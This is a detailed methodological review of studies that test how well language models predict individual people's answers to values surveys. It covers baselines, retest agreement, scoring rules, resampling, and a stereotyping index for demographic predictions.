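| Most similar person out of 1,600 | 65.65% | 47.55% |
| Most similar cluster out of 1,600 | 70.39% | 54.36% |
| Most similar person in the whole pool | 69.83% | 53.51% |
| Most similar cluster in the whole pool | 73.73% | 59.47% |

After reading 200 statements from each person, GPT-4o did slightly worse on the polar questions than a program that gave everyone in the world the same answers, and 13 points worse on the refined questions. The best lookup program, which used a cluster of 24 people, beat GPT-4o by 10 points on the polar questions and 24 on the refined ones. Jiang and colleagues chose the cluster size by looking at the scores they report, which inflates this program's results somewhat but can't explain gaps that large.

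The majority baseline and the lookups had an advantage, though, because they had access to other people's answers to the probe questions. For a question about divorce, they could count how thousands of respondents answered it. GPT-4o was given only one person's answers to other questions, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training about opinion on divorce. It also had to predict how respondents would answer a particular survey question with particular options, which is narrower than predicting what people think about the topic.

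Given the inequality, it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-4o learned nothing about individuals. Its accuracy rose by almost nine points when it saw the 200 statements. But it started ten points below the majority baseline, so it had a poor idea of what the typical respondent says. The statements may have helped by correcting this, since anybody's answers show a model what kind of answers people give to this survey. Lorge and Diamond's weaker judges gained from similar hints.

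We can't tell from the accuracy figures how much of the nine-point gain came from learning about respondents in general and how much from learning about the person. Giving GPT-4o 200 statements from a different person and then asking about the original one would help separate the two. If accuracy stayed near 63%, the model would have learned mainly about respondents in general.

The lookups are better evidence that individual values are predictable. The best lookup uses the same pool of people as the majority baseline and adds only the person's own 200 answers. Those answers raised accuracy from 64.95% to 73.73% on the polar questions and from 48.70% to 59.47% on the refined ones. So the answers contain information about the individual, and GPT-4o failed to extract much of it.

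### Training a model on other people's answers

Jiang and colleagues trained their own versions of Llama-3.1-8B, called IndieValueReasoners, to see how much of this information a language model could use. Each training example contains demonstrations from one person, the possible statements for one further question, and the statement the person chose. From many such examples, the model learns which answers tend to go together.

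The models were trained on answers to all 253 questions, including those later used as probes, but not on answers from the 800 test people. Like the majority baseline and the lookups, a trained model therefore benefits from other people's answers to the question it must predict. Its score can't show whether it could predict an answer to a question that no survey has asked.

The best IndieValueReasoner, a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 74.74% on the polar questions and 60.60% on the refined ones. Before training, the model scored 37.97% on the refined questions. Jiang and colleagues report two polar scores for the untrained model, 54.34% and 58.20%, so training added about 20 or 16.5 points there. Although the model is small, it scored well above GPT-4o after training.

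The trained model beats the best lookup, which counts matching answers without using their meaning, by only about one point in each version. Both methods may be close to the limit of what can be predicted about a 201st survey answer from 200 others, or they may share a weakness that a better model could overcome. Retest agreement would help settle this, since we can't expect a model to predict people's answers much better than their own earlier answers do.

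Jiang and colleagues think the language model has an advantage because it needed so little data. They compare the best IndieValueReasoner, which averaged 67.67% over the two versions of the test, with the lookup that could search only 1,600 people, which averaged 62.38%. If both had learned from the same 1,600 people, this would be good evidence that language models learn more from each respondent.

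The paper is inconsistent about the amount of training data. In several places it describes 1,600 as a number of individuals. It describes a smaller model's 800 examples per question as 200 in each of four formats, and elsewhere refers to 200 individuals per question. The safest reading is that the best model had 1,600 examples for each of the 253 questions, or about 400,000 in total. The examples for any one question may come from fewer than 1,600 people. But since Jiang and colleagues sampled people for each question, the full set may come from far more than 1,600. In that case, the model learned how opinions combine from many more people than the lookup could search.

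The experiments with different training data are more informative. A model trained only on polar questions scored 73.59% on them but 44.08% on refined ones. A model trained only on refined questions did well on both, scoring 59.94% on refined questions and 73.25% on polar ones. This makes sense because a refined answer, such as that a woman feels "quite secure", gives both her side and the degree, while a polar answer gives only her side.

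The number of statements per person used in training also mattered. A model trained on 50 did well when given few statements about someone but made poor use of more. A model trained on 200 struggled when given fewer. Training with a random number between 50 and 200 worked better overall, although this model fell slightly behind when the test supplied 150 or 200. The best model trained on both kinds of example. A chatbot that learns about its user gradually would face the same difficulty, because it has to make sensible guesses whether it has seen few or many remarks.

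Jiang and colleagues also trained one model on demographic facts and another on value statements, using 800 examples per question for each, and tested both models on both kinds of information.

| Training data | Tested with statements | Tested with demographic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 63.81% | 67.42% |
| Value statements only | 73.45% | 62.84% |
| Half of each | 73.74% | 68.02% |

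These two trained models allow a fairer comparison of statements and demographic facts than GPT-4o does, because both had learned in training what respondents usually answer. When each model got the kind of information it had trained on, the one given statements scored six points higher than the one given demographic facts, which was only two and a half points above the majority baseline. The paper's conclusion about demographics therefore has better support here than in the GPT-4o results.

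The table also shows that the models learned narrowly. The model trained on demographic facts did worse than the majority baseline when given 200 opinions instead, and so did the model trained on opinions when given only demographic facts. Someone who understood how a person's circumstances and opinions relate could work from either. Training on both kinds of information solved the problem without hurting performance on either test.

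### Models trained on one continent

Training also reduced the differences in accuracy between groups. The Value Inequity Index of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 2.97 to 2.22. Before training, the model was least accurate for South Americans and most accurate for people from Oceania. Training raised its accuracy by 18 points for South America, 14 for North America and 12.5 for Oceania.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a separate model on respondents from each of six continents and tested all six models on people from every continent. Performance depended on where the training data came from, which suggests that opinions don't fit together in the same way everywhere. The European, North American and Asian models were each the best of the six at predicting people from their own continent. The South American model came second to the North American model at predicting South Americans, and the African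 model came second to the European model at predicting Africans.

Jiang and colleagues connect these two exceptions to geographical closeness and the common impression that the continents in each pair have influenced each other. Such explanations are easy to find after the fact, and six models are too few to test this one. A model trained on people from all over the world did as well as or better than the continental models in every region. Training on data from a respondent's own region evidently helps a model predict that person, but it can learn much of the same from data from elsewhere.

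Oceania was unusual because every model except the one trained on African respondents predicted its respondents well, yet the model trained on Oceanian respondents did badly everywhere except Oceania and North America. All of the Oceanian respondents came from New Zealand, and Jiang and colleagues suspected that they were too similar for a model to learn from them how people differ.

They checked this with Shannon's evenness index, which ecologists use to measure how evenly animals are distributed over species. For a question with S possible answers, of which answer *i* gets a share p_i, the index is

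J′ = −Σ p_i ln(p_i) / ln(S)

Normalized entropy equals 1 if every answer is equally common and approaches 0 as everyone gives the same one. For a question with two answers, a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.47. Oceania had a lower value than the other continents, so its respondents clustered more around the same answers.

This explains both halves of the result. If 90 of 100 people give the same answer, a model can be right about most of them without any other information. But a model trained on those 100 people has only ten examples from which to learn who gives the other answer. The other continents' models predict New Zealanders well, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that New Zealanders combine their opinions in an unusual way that doesn't carry over to other countries.

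The result also affects how to interpret ordinary chatbots' regional scores. New Zealanders would have been easier to predict regardless of a model's training text, which researchers often use to explain better performance on people from rich, English-speaking countries. Training text may still be part of the reason here.

### Newer models

A search in late 2026 found no rerun of the full test on models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The scores of 55% to 65% are from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

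Wang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a replication of IndieValueCatalog. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the answers of 40 WVS respondents from each of 12 countries, written as statements in its style. This was the baseline for their own method, in which a model first summarizes the person's views on each subject. They hid one whole subject at a time, so their experiment is a stricter test than the original of whether a model can apply what it has learned about a person to a new subject.

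Gemini got 52.1% right with the statements and 57.4% with the summaries. With the statements, it scored 68.8% on security and 63.7% on ethical norms. It scored under 40% on economic values and on the postmaterialist index, which were also hard for the 2024 models.

These figures can't be compared with the earlier ones to measure progress, because the people, questions and scoring all differ. On a ten-point scale, Wang and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it falls in the same band as the real answer (1–4, 5–6 or 7–10). They also treat "agree" and "strongly agree" as the same answer, but require an exact match on most other questions with numbered options. They compare the statements with other ways of describing a respondent, but not with a baseline that predicts the most common answer for everyone, so it isn't clear whether 52.1% is better than that baseline.

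When they removed demographic facts from the summaries, accuracy on the hidden subject fell from 57.4% to 54.8%. When they hid no subject, so that the summaries covered the answers the model had to give, removing these facts lowered accuracy only from 90.8% to 90.5%. Demographic facts seem to be most useful where the person's own statements don't cover a subject, which fits the finding that these facts added little once GPT-4o had plenty of statements.

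The test by Du and colleagues is closer to the original in design, since it gives a model up to 232 of a person's answers and asks it to predict others. But they ran it on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was new by late 2026. They too found that accuracy rises as the model gets more of a person's answers. They also report that turning the answers into a life story, and having the model consider the person's thoughts, feelings and habits separately, raised accuracy by more than 10% over a system that fetched only the answers most relevant to each question.

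Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 WVS questions to four models, all more recent than these: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked in seven languages and for thirteen countries. They compared the models' answers with the distribution of answers in each country, not with any one person's answers. Jiang and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could run the individual test on these models.

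## What should a model's score be compared with?

If a current model scored 70% on IndieValueCatalog, we couldn't tell from that score alone whether it had learned anything about individuals. A score of 70% would be excellent on questions where people split evenly over four answers, but poor on questions where 80% of people give the same answer. Each comparison in the table rules out a different uninteresting explanation for a good score.

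| Comparison | Information it uses | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | The answer options | It has some idea of what people think |
| Majority baseline | Other people's answers to the question | It distinguishes between people |
| Demographic lookup | Answers from the person's demographic group | It distinguishes between members of a group |
| Similar respondents | Answers from people with similar opinions | It gets more from a person's answers than matching does |
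| Trained non-language model | Statistical links between answers | It gets more from a person's answers than those links do |
| Another person's profile | Somebody else's answers | It uses information about this person |
| Human judge | Acquaintance with the person | It predicts better than someone close to them |

### From random choice to trained programs

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) scored models on 150 General Social Survey questions that 1,052 American adults had answered. Random guessing got 35% right. Giving everyone the most common answer in the sample got 59.3% right, so a model could score 24 points above random guessing just by predicting typical answers.

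The majority baseline also depends on which group's most common answers are used. When Park and colleagues took them from the public 2022 GSS, the baseline was 56.3% on the 132 questions they could compare. This version is a little weaker, but a researcher could have used it before interviewing anyone. In an international survey, using each country's own most common answer will usually make the baseline stronger.

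A *demographic lookup* predicts that a person will give the most common answer among people with the same demographic characteristics. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) built one that starts with a narrow group and widens it, up to everyone if necessary, until it includes enough people. They built it from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half, so nobody's own answer was used to predict it.

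They also trained two programs on the same facts. Logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight and adds the weights up, scored 62.2% on their GSS questions, compared with 58.9% for the lookup. A random forest, which combines the votes of 300 decision trees, scored 58.3%. A more complicated baseline isn't necessarily stronger, so it makes sense to run several and compare the model with the best.

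A lookup of similar respondents, as in IndieValueCatalog, uses the person's opinions instead of their demographic facts. A trained non-language model can use both. Park and colleagues trained *gradient-boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For each question, they used other participants' data to train the trees to predict an answer from a participant's demographic facts and the rest of their survey answers.

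With data from 25 participants, the trees scored 57.6%, below the majority baseline. They scored 66.9% with 100 participants, 69.8% with 200 and 72.6% with 841. So a language model that gets 70% right without seeing anyone's answer to the question does about as well as the trees do with data from 200 participants. That is valuable if nobody has asked the question yet, but less so if a survey of 800 people is already available.

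### Somebody else's profile

These baselines don't show whether a language model used what it was told about the person. Researchers can check this by swapping in another person's answers.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The model was right 62.3% of the time when the prompt contained about 130 of the person's own answers, and 60.4% of the time when it contained another respondent's. That difference of 1.8 points is small next to the gain of eight or nine points over a prompt with no profile, so most of the benefit came from seeing anybody's answers. The size of the difference is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports it as −3.5 points, which would mean that the model did better with the wrong person's answers.

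The difference was larger, at 4.6 points, on contested questions, roughly those where the split was closer than 71 to 29. When nearly everyone agrees, a profile adds little, so an average over all questions can hide a real effect.

A wrong profile can also mislead a model. Xu and colleagues developed a method that turns a person's answers into numbers and uses them to adjust the model's internal activity. On a second American survey, the method scored 63.3% with the right person's numbers, 60.9% with the average of everyone's and 58.0% with somebody else's. Using the right person's numbers instead of the average therefore raised the score by 2.4 points. The gap between the right and wrong person's numbers is larger, at 5.3 points, because the wrong person's numbers lowered the score to 2.9 points below the average profile's.

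The swap is the hardest test when the two people have the same demographics, because a model can't pass just by inferring each person's group from their answers.

### Relatives as judges

The best evidence on how well people predict someone they know comes from medicine. When a patient can't decide about treatment, doctors often ask a *surrogate*, usually a relative, what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes how researchers test these predictions by asking patients which treatments they would want in an imagined situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asking each surrogate to predict the patient's choices. Sixteen such studies included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates.

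*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review in which surrogates were right 68% of the time. Across the studies covered in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, their median accuracy was 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%.

Human judges' scores should be compared with a baseline too. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs who considered treatments for a stroke. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts, gives the score for always predicting the most common choice.

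| Choice | Surrogates | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard randomized trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

The surrogates did slightly worse than this baseline in all three cases. They couldn't know what the other patients had chosen, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, as it was to GPT-4o. But a score of 96% isn't evidence that they understood the patients.

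The study also reports *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the observed agreement, and E is the agreement expected if the surrogates' predictions were unrelated to their own patients' choices. In the first case, 97.5% of patients chose the drug and surrogates predicted it for 97.5% of them, so E is 0.975² + 0.025², or 0.951. With A at 0.96, kappa is only 0.18. In a fourth case, about a different kind of trial, kappa was −0.02.

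It isn't clear that talking about the patient's wishes makes surrogates much more accurate. The review that found 68% accuracy found no significant benefit from earlier discussions, but a 1997 study in the dementia review found that surrogates were more accurate after hearing the patient discuss their values. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people try to follow their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside.

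These results concern ventilators and resuscitation, so 68% is not a target for a model that predicts views on divorce. Setting that target would require a spouse or close friend to predict the person's answers to the same survey questions. The comparison would be informative because a spouse knows decades of detail about one person, while a model has learned a great deal about what people in general say.

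### Retest agreement is not a ceiling

Retest agreement is not an upper limit on a model's score, although researchers often treat it as one. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, but a model could still predict their answers more accurately than that.

If a woman gives her usual answer to a yes/no question 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, her retest agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, because her answers match when she gives either the usual answer twice or the other answer twice. But a predictor that always picks her usual answer is right 90% of the time.

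The same holds for any number of options. If she gives answer *k* with probability p_k, her retest agreement is the sum of the p_k². The best possible accuracy is the largest of the probabilities, p_max. Since no p_k is larger than p_max,

Σ p_k² ≤ p_max · Σ p_k = p_max

The best predictor does better than her own earlier answer unless she always gives the same answer or is equally likely to give each of the answers she ever gives.

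A perfect imitation of a person would score the same as that person's retest agreement. A simulation that gave the unusual answer as often as she does, but at random times unrelated to hers, would match her 82% of the time. A model would predict her best by always giving her usual answer, which would make it more consistent than she is.

The best possible score can exceed retest agreement, by an amount that depends on how people's inconsistency is spread across the questions. Suppose all the questions were yes/no and retest agreement was 79.5%. If everyone were equally inconsistent on every question, they would give their usual answer 88.4% of the time, and a perfect predictor would score 88.4%. If people were consistent on 59% of the questions and answered the rest at random, a perfect predictor would score 79.5%, the same as retest agreement.

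Memory has the opposite effect. Suppose the woman remembers and repeats her first answer half the time, and otherwise answers afresh. Her retest agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82, or 91%, but the best possible predictor still scores 90%, so no model could match her retest agreement.

Park and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the two-week correlations in their participants' answers with earlier estimates of the same questions' reliability. Those estimates came from GSS interviews two years apart and separated measurement error from real changes of opinion. The two-week correlations averaged 0.81 and the reliabilities 0.73. Since real change would have lowered the first figure, they suspect that some participants remembered their answers, or that answering online made them more consistent. They conclude that 79.5% is a demanding benchmark. That may be right, but independent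 lapses mean the true ceiling is above retest agreement, and the study doesn't establish which effect is larger.

### Adjusting a score

There are two common ways to adjust a score for people's inconsistency. One divides the score by retest agreement. The other also subtracts a baseline:

share of the gap = (score − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

Suppose the majority baseline is 60% and retest agreement is 80%.

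| Predictor | Accuracy | Score ÷ retest | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 60% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Model A | 64% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 72% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Division makes a majority guess look three quarters as good as a perfect result, although the guess uses no information about any individual. It also makes the two models look similar, although Model B improves on the baseline by three times as much as Model A.

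Real scores can also look high when divided by retest agreement, even if they barely beat the baseline. In the study by Park and colleagues, a model given only demographic facts scored 60.4%, about one point above the majority baseline. Divided by retest agreement, its score was 0.77, but its share of the gap between the baseline and retest agreement was (60.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about 0.05. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) quotes ratios of 85% and 88% from the first two tests of detailed simulations. Those ratios are hard to judge without a baseline.

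The share of the gap is the better measure, but it depends on the choice of baseline. A simulation built from interviews and surveys, which scored 72.8%, covers 67% of the gap measured from the majority baseline and 3% measured from the gradient-boosted trees. The share is also unstable when the baseline is close to retest agreement. With a baseline of 78% and retest agreement of 80%, one extra point of accuracy raises the share by 0.5. The share can also exceed 1, because retest agreement isn't a true ceiling. For the woman who gives her usual answer 90% of the time, and whose retest agreement is therefore 82%, a perfect predictor would reach (90 − 60) / (82 − 60), or 1.36, over a baseline of 60%. Publishing the raw score, the baseline and retest agreement next to any adjusted figure is safest.

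### Two correlations

For answers on a numerical scale, researchers often report the correlation between predicted and real answers. They can calculate it in two ways that give very different results. In this invented example, four people rate how justifiable three acts are, from 1 to 10, and the model's predictions are in brackets.

| Person | Stealing | Fare dodging | Divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
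| Ada | 3 (3) | 6 (6) | 9 (9) |
| Ben | 3 (1) | 6 (4) | 9 (7) |
| Carl | 1 (3) | 4 (6) | 7 (9) |
| Dina | 1 (1) | 4 (4) | 7 (7) |

The correlation between predicted and real ratings is 1 along each row, across questions for one person, but 0 down each column, across people for one question. For example, Ada and Ben both rate stealing 3, and Carl and Dina both rate it 1, but in each pair the model predicts 3 for one person and 1 for the other. The model correctly predicts that people condemn stealing more than divorce, which Cronbach would have called stereotype accuracy, but its predictions contain no information about who is stricter than whom.

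Park and colleagues found a gap almost this large in five economic games, in which participants decided how much real money to keep, give away or contribute. When the model had only demographic facts, the correlation between its predictions and participants' choices averaged 0.56 across games for each person, but 0.04 across people within each game. The first figure is higher mostly because nearly everyone hands over more money in some games than in others. Even the participants' own retest correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.44 when calculated across people.

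A test of whether a model can tell people apart should therefore report the correlation across people for each question. Peng and colleagues did so and got an average of 0.20. They point out that an earlier study's much higher figure came from correlating across questions. Neither correlation falls when a model's predictions are consistently too high or too low, so the test should also report the distance between predicted and actual answers.

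### Asking for probabilities

Accuracy doesn't always reflect what a model has learned about a person. Suppose 70% of people say they feel secure, but a man's other answers lower the probability for him to 55%. The best single guess is still "secure", so a model that has learned this about him gets the same score as one that hasn't. A test that asks for probabilities can give credit for what the model has learned.

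*Log-loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's real answer:

log-loss = −ln(p_real)

The *Brier score* is the sum of the squared errors over all the options:

Brier = Σ_k (p_k − o_k)²

where p_k is the probability for option *k*, and o_k is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both. With two options, they work out as follows.

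| Probability given to the real answer | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| 0% | Infinite | 2.00 |

Log-loss penalizes confident errors much more severely than the Brier score, which can't go above 2. If the model assigned zero probability to even one answer that the person gave, its average log-loss is infinite.

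Both are *proper* scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Among people like the man above, 55% of whom feel secure, a prediction of 55% has the best expected Brier score, 0.495. Predicting the population's 70% gives 0.54, and predicting "secure" with certainty gives 0.90.

A model's Brier score is easier to interpret when divided by a baseline's. The *Brier skill score* is 1 minus this ratio, so 0 means no improvement over the baseline and 1 means perfect prediction. Park and colleagues used the sample's distribution of answers as the baseline in a test with 200 participants. A model given demographic facts had a skill score of only 0.03, although its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated. With interviews and survey answers, the skill score was 0.28.

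Getting usable probabilities from a model takes some care. Chen and colleagues asked models to write down a probability for every option, and Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a valid reply to 85% of the WVS prompts. Xu and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer options directly from the model. They found these poorly calibrated and used other respondents' answers to correct them for each question. The corrected probabilities are therefore based partly on the same kind of data as a majority baseline.

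### Near misses

Partial credit makes sense on an ordered scale. Peng and colleagues divide the distance between the predicted and real answers by the range of the scale, then subtract the result from 1. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. These scores look high even for useless predictions, and random answers in their study averaged 0.63.

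The baseline has to suit the measure used to score the model. If 40% of people answer 1, 30% answer 4 and 30% answer 5, the most common answer is 1, but predicting it for everyone gives an average error of 2.1 points. Predicting the median answer, 4, gives an average error of 1.5. A model scored on average error would therefore have too easy a target if it were compared with the most common answer.

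Chen and colleagues also give partial credit for probabilities, using the *earth-mover's distance*. This is the average number of steps between the predicted answers and the real one. If a woman feels very secure and the model gives 50% to "very secure", 30% to "quite secure" and 20% to "not very secure", the distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.7 steps. When measured against a single answer, the distance isn't a proper scoring rule, because a model can minimize its expected error by putting all the probability on the median. The *ranked probability score* avoids this problem and still gives credit for near misses. It applies the Brier score's squared errors to cumulative probabilities.

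### Resampling people

The 93,600 predictions per model in IndieValueCatalog concern only 800 people. If a model misjudges how religious a man is, it may get many of his answers wrong, so the 117 predictions about him are not independent evidence. If errors about the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of the average score is 1 + 116 × 0.05, or 6.8, times what it would be if the errors were independent. A confidence interval that assumes independence should then be 2.6 times as wide.

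A *bootstrap* that resamples people solves the problem. The researcher draws 800 people at random from the 800, allowing repeats, keeps each person's answers together and recalculates the score. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. To compare two models, the researcher scores both on the same draw each time and records the difference. Calculated this way, Xu and colleagues' interval for the 1.8-point effect of swapping profiles runs from 1.5 to 2.2 points.

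Chen and colleagues resampled individual answers and then checked the result by resampling respondents. Resampling respondents made almost no difference, because fewer than 8% of the respondents in either sample had answered more than one question. It could make a large difference in a test where each person answers 39 questions or more.

Resampling people shows how much the score might change with other people, but not with other questions. If a test has only a few dozen probe questions and is meant to measure how well a model predicts values in general, the questions are a sample too. Park and colleagues resampled both participants and questions when they tested whether a simulation's answers were closer to the person's own answers or to answers predicted from demographic facts.

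## Do models predict the person or the demographic group?

A model given only a person's demographics can at best predict the person's group, because it can't distinguish people with identical profiles, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes. Chen and colleagues examine whether models can do even that in a study released in July 2026.

### Four models and a lookup table

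They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B on ten GSS questions on topics like abortion and the death penalty, and on 16 WVS questions on topics like immigration and the importance of God. The GSS prompts gave a respondent's age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. The WVS prompts gave age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside.

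In one version of the prompt, Chen and colleagues asked for a single answer. In the other, they asked for a probability for every option and counted the most probable one as the model's answer. Their main comparison was the demographic lookup, which matched people by degree, race, sex and political views on the GSS and by country, education and age group on the WVS.

| Predictor | GSS, one answer | GSS, probabilities | WVS, one answer | WVS, probabilities |
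|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 59% | 39% | 39–40% |

The lookup's score varies slightly between models because Chen and colleagues compared it with each model only where the model gave a valid reply. On the WVS probability prompts, Haiku gave no valid reply 40% of the time, and counting those failures as errors lowers its score from 26.9% to 16%.

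On the GSS, the best model tied with the lookup. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the model being 2.8 points worse to 2.2 points better, so either could have a small advantage. Logistic regression, given the same facts as the models, scored 62.2%, higher than both. On the WVS, every model scored at least 11 points below the lookup.

The WVS gap looks much smaller on other measures. Eleven of the 16 questions use ten-point scales, where the exact number is hard to predict. Sonnet's single answers were off by 1.84 points on average and the lookup's by 1.74. The lookup would have done a little better on this measure by predicting the median instead of the most common answer. Sonnet's log-loss was 1.88 and the lookup's 1.85, so they typically gave the real answer probabilities of about 15.3% and 15.7%. The Brier scores were further apart, at 0.81 and 0.74. Sonnet's guesses were therefore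 nearly as close as the lookup's, but much less often exactly right. The lookup could easily learn which numbers people favour, because it had thousands of answers on the same scale.

### Why the totals look better

The models did much better at reproducing the overall spread of answers. Chen and colleagues measured this with *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If 60% of people say yes to a question, a model that predicts 72% has a divergence of 0.012, and one that predicts 100% has 0.24.

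With the probability prompt, the models' divergence was 0.011 to 0.023 on the GSS and 0.037 to 0.046 on the WVS. This WVS range excludes Llama-3.1-8B, which seldom gave a valid reply. With the single-answer prompt, the divergence was 0.056 to 0.090 on the GSS and 0.23 to 0.38 on the WVS. A divergence of 0.012 can mean an error of 12 percentage points on a yes/no question, so Chen and colleagues are generous in describing the best GSS results as "essentially the human distribution".

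Predicting a single answer for each person distorts the group totals because it leaves out minority answers, as when a model answers "quite secure" for everyone. Predicting probabilities instead can restore those answers to the totals without identifying which people would give them.

A prompt change that improves predictions of individuals' answers can make the predicted totals for the group less accurate. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked models to predict 340 GSS respondents' confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. A formal, survey-style prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual answers, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, but moved its totals further from the real ones.

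### How much a group explains

*Eta-squared*, written η², is the share of the variation in people's answers that group membership explains:

η² = Σ_g n_g (x̄_g − x̄)² / Σ_i (x_i − x̄)²

Here x_i is person *i*'s answer, x̄ is the average of all answers, and n_g and x̄_g are the size and average of group *g*. η² is 0 if all groups have the same average, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer.

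Suppose three liberals answer 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and three conservatives answer 4, 7 and 10. The group averages are 5 and 7, and the overall average is 6. The squared distances of the six answers from 6 are 16, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 16, which add up to 42. Replacing each answer with its group's average gives six squared distances of 1, which add up to 6. So η² is 6/42, or 0.14. Politics explains 14% of the variation, and the other 86% is disagreement among liberals and among conservatives.

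Real groups usually explain less than that. *The Cultural Divide* (Desmet and Wacziarg, 2021) used the GSS to study how much American identity groups differ. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, Desmet and Wacziarg report results for 1972 to 2016 using a measure similar to η². Averaged over the survey's questions, gender accounted for 0.6% of the differences between people's answers, race for 1.1%, party for 1.4% and education for 2.4%.

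Chen and colleagues calculate η² for a model's predictions as well and subtract the figure for real people. They call the result the *stereotyping index*:

Δη² = η²_model − η²_human

A positive index means that group membership explains more of the variation in the model's predictions than in people's answers. The median index was positive for all four models on both surveys. Larger models were not reliably better. On the GSS with the probability prompt, Sonnet's median was 0.104 and Haiku's was 0.059. A second measure, which doesn't treat the answers as numbers, gave a similar result.

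The most extreme case is a GSS question about confidence in the people running banks. The share of respondents with "a great deal" of confidence varied only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, ranging from most liberal to most conservative. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's predictions. On a question about whether men should work while women look after the home, political views explained about 10% of the variation for people and 60% to 69% for models.

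### Exaggeration or best guesses?

A high index can have two causes, which the six-person example shows.

| | Liberals | Conservatives | η² | Stereotyping index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2, 5, 8 | 4, 7, 10 | 0.14 | |
| Flattened groups | 5, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 7 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Exaggerated gap | 2, 3, 4 | 8, 9, 10 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The flattened predictions get both group averages exactly right, but their index is higher because they remove all disagreement within each group. Chen and colleagues present their finding as the opposite of the common worry that models flatten groups, but flattening also raises the index, so a model can flatten groups and still show the effect they report. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that simulations based only on demographics tend to reduce variation within groups.

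We should also expect flattening from any program that makes one best guess per person. If 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals support a policy, the most accurate guess is that every conservative supports it and no liberal does. This turns a real gap of 10 points into one of 100, even if the program has the correct percentages for both groups. A fair test would therefore compare a model's predictions with those of a statistical program that has the same facts. Huang and Lee compared how much the two sets of predictions varied on two vaccine questions. The statistical program's predictions varied 71% and 83% as much as people's answers. GPT-5.4-mini's varied about a quarter as much as people's answers, so best guessing explains only part of its flattening.

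Best guessing probably can't explain the bank result. The political groups differ so little that the most common answer is likely to be the same in all of them, so a well-informed program would give nearly everyone that answer. The model instead introduced a political divide that barely exists. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found a similar error in a question about how long people kept their windows open. Simulated Black respondents reported shorter times than simulated white respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations, while the real difference was small and went the other way.

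Sample size may explain some of the smaller index values. Chen and colleagues calculated people's η² from the full surveys, but they had model predictions for only about 100 respondents per question. In a sample of 100 divided into seven groups, η² averages 6/99, or 0.06, even if the groups don't differ, because the averages of small groups vary by chance. That is a large part of a median index of about 0.1, but a small part of the 0.65 for banks. The effect is larger when there are more groups, such as when people are grouped by country.

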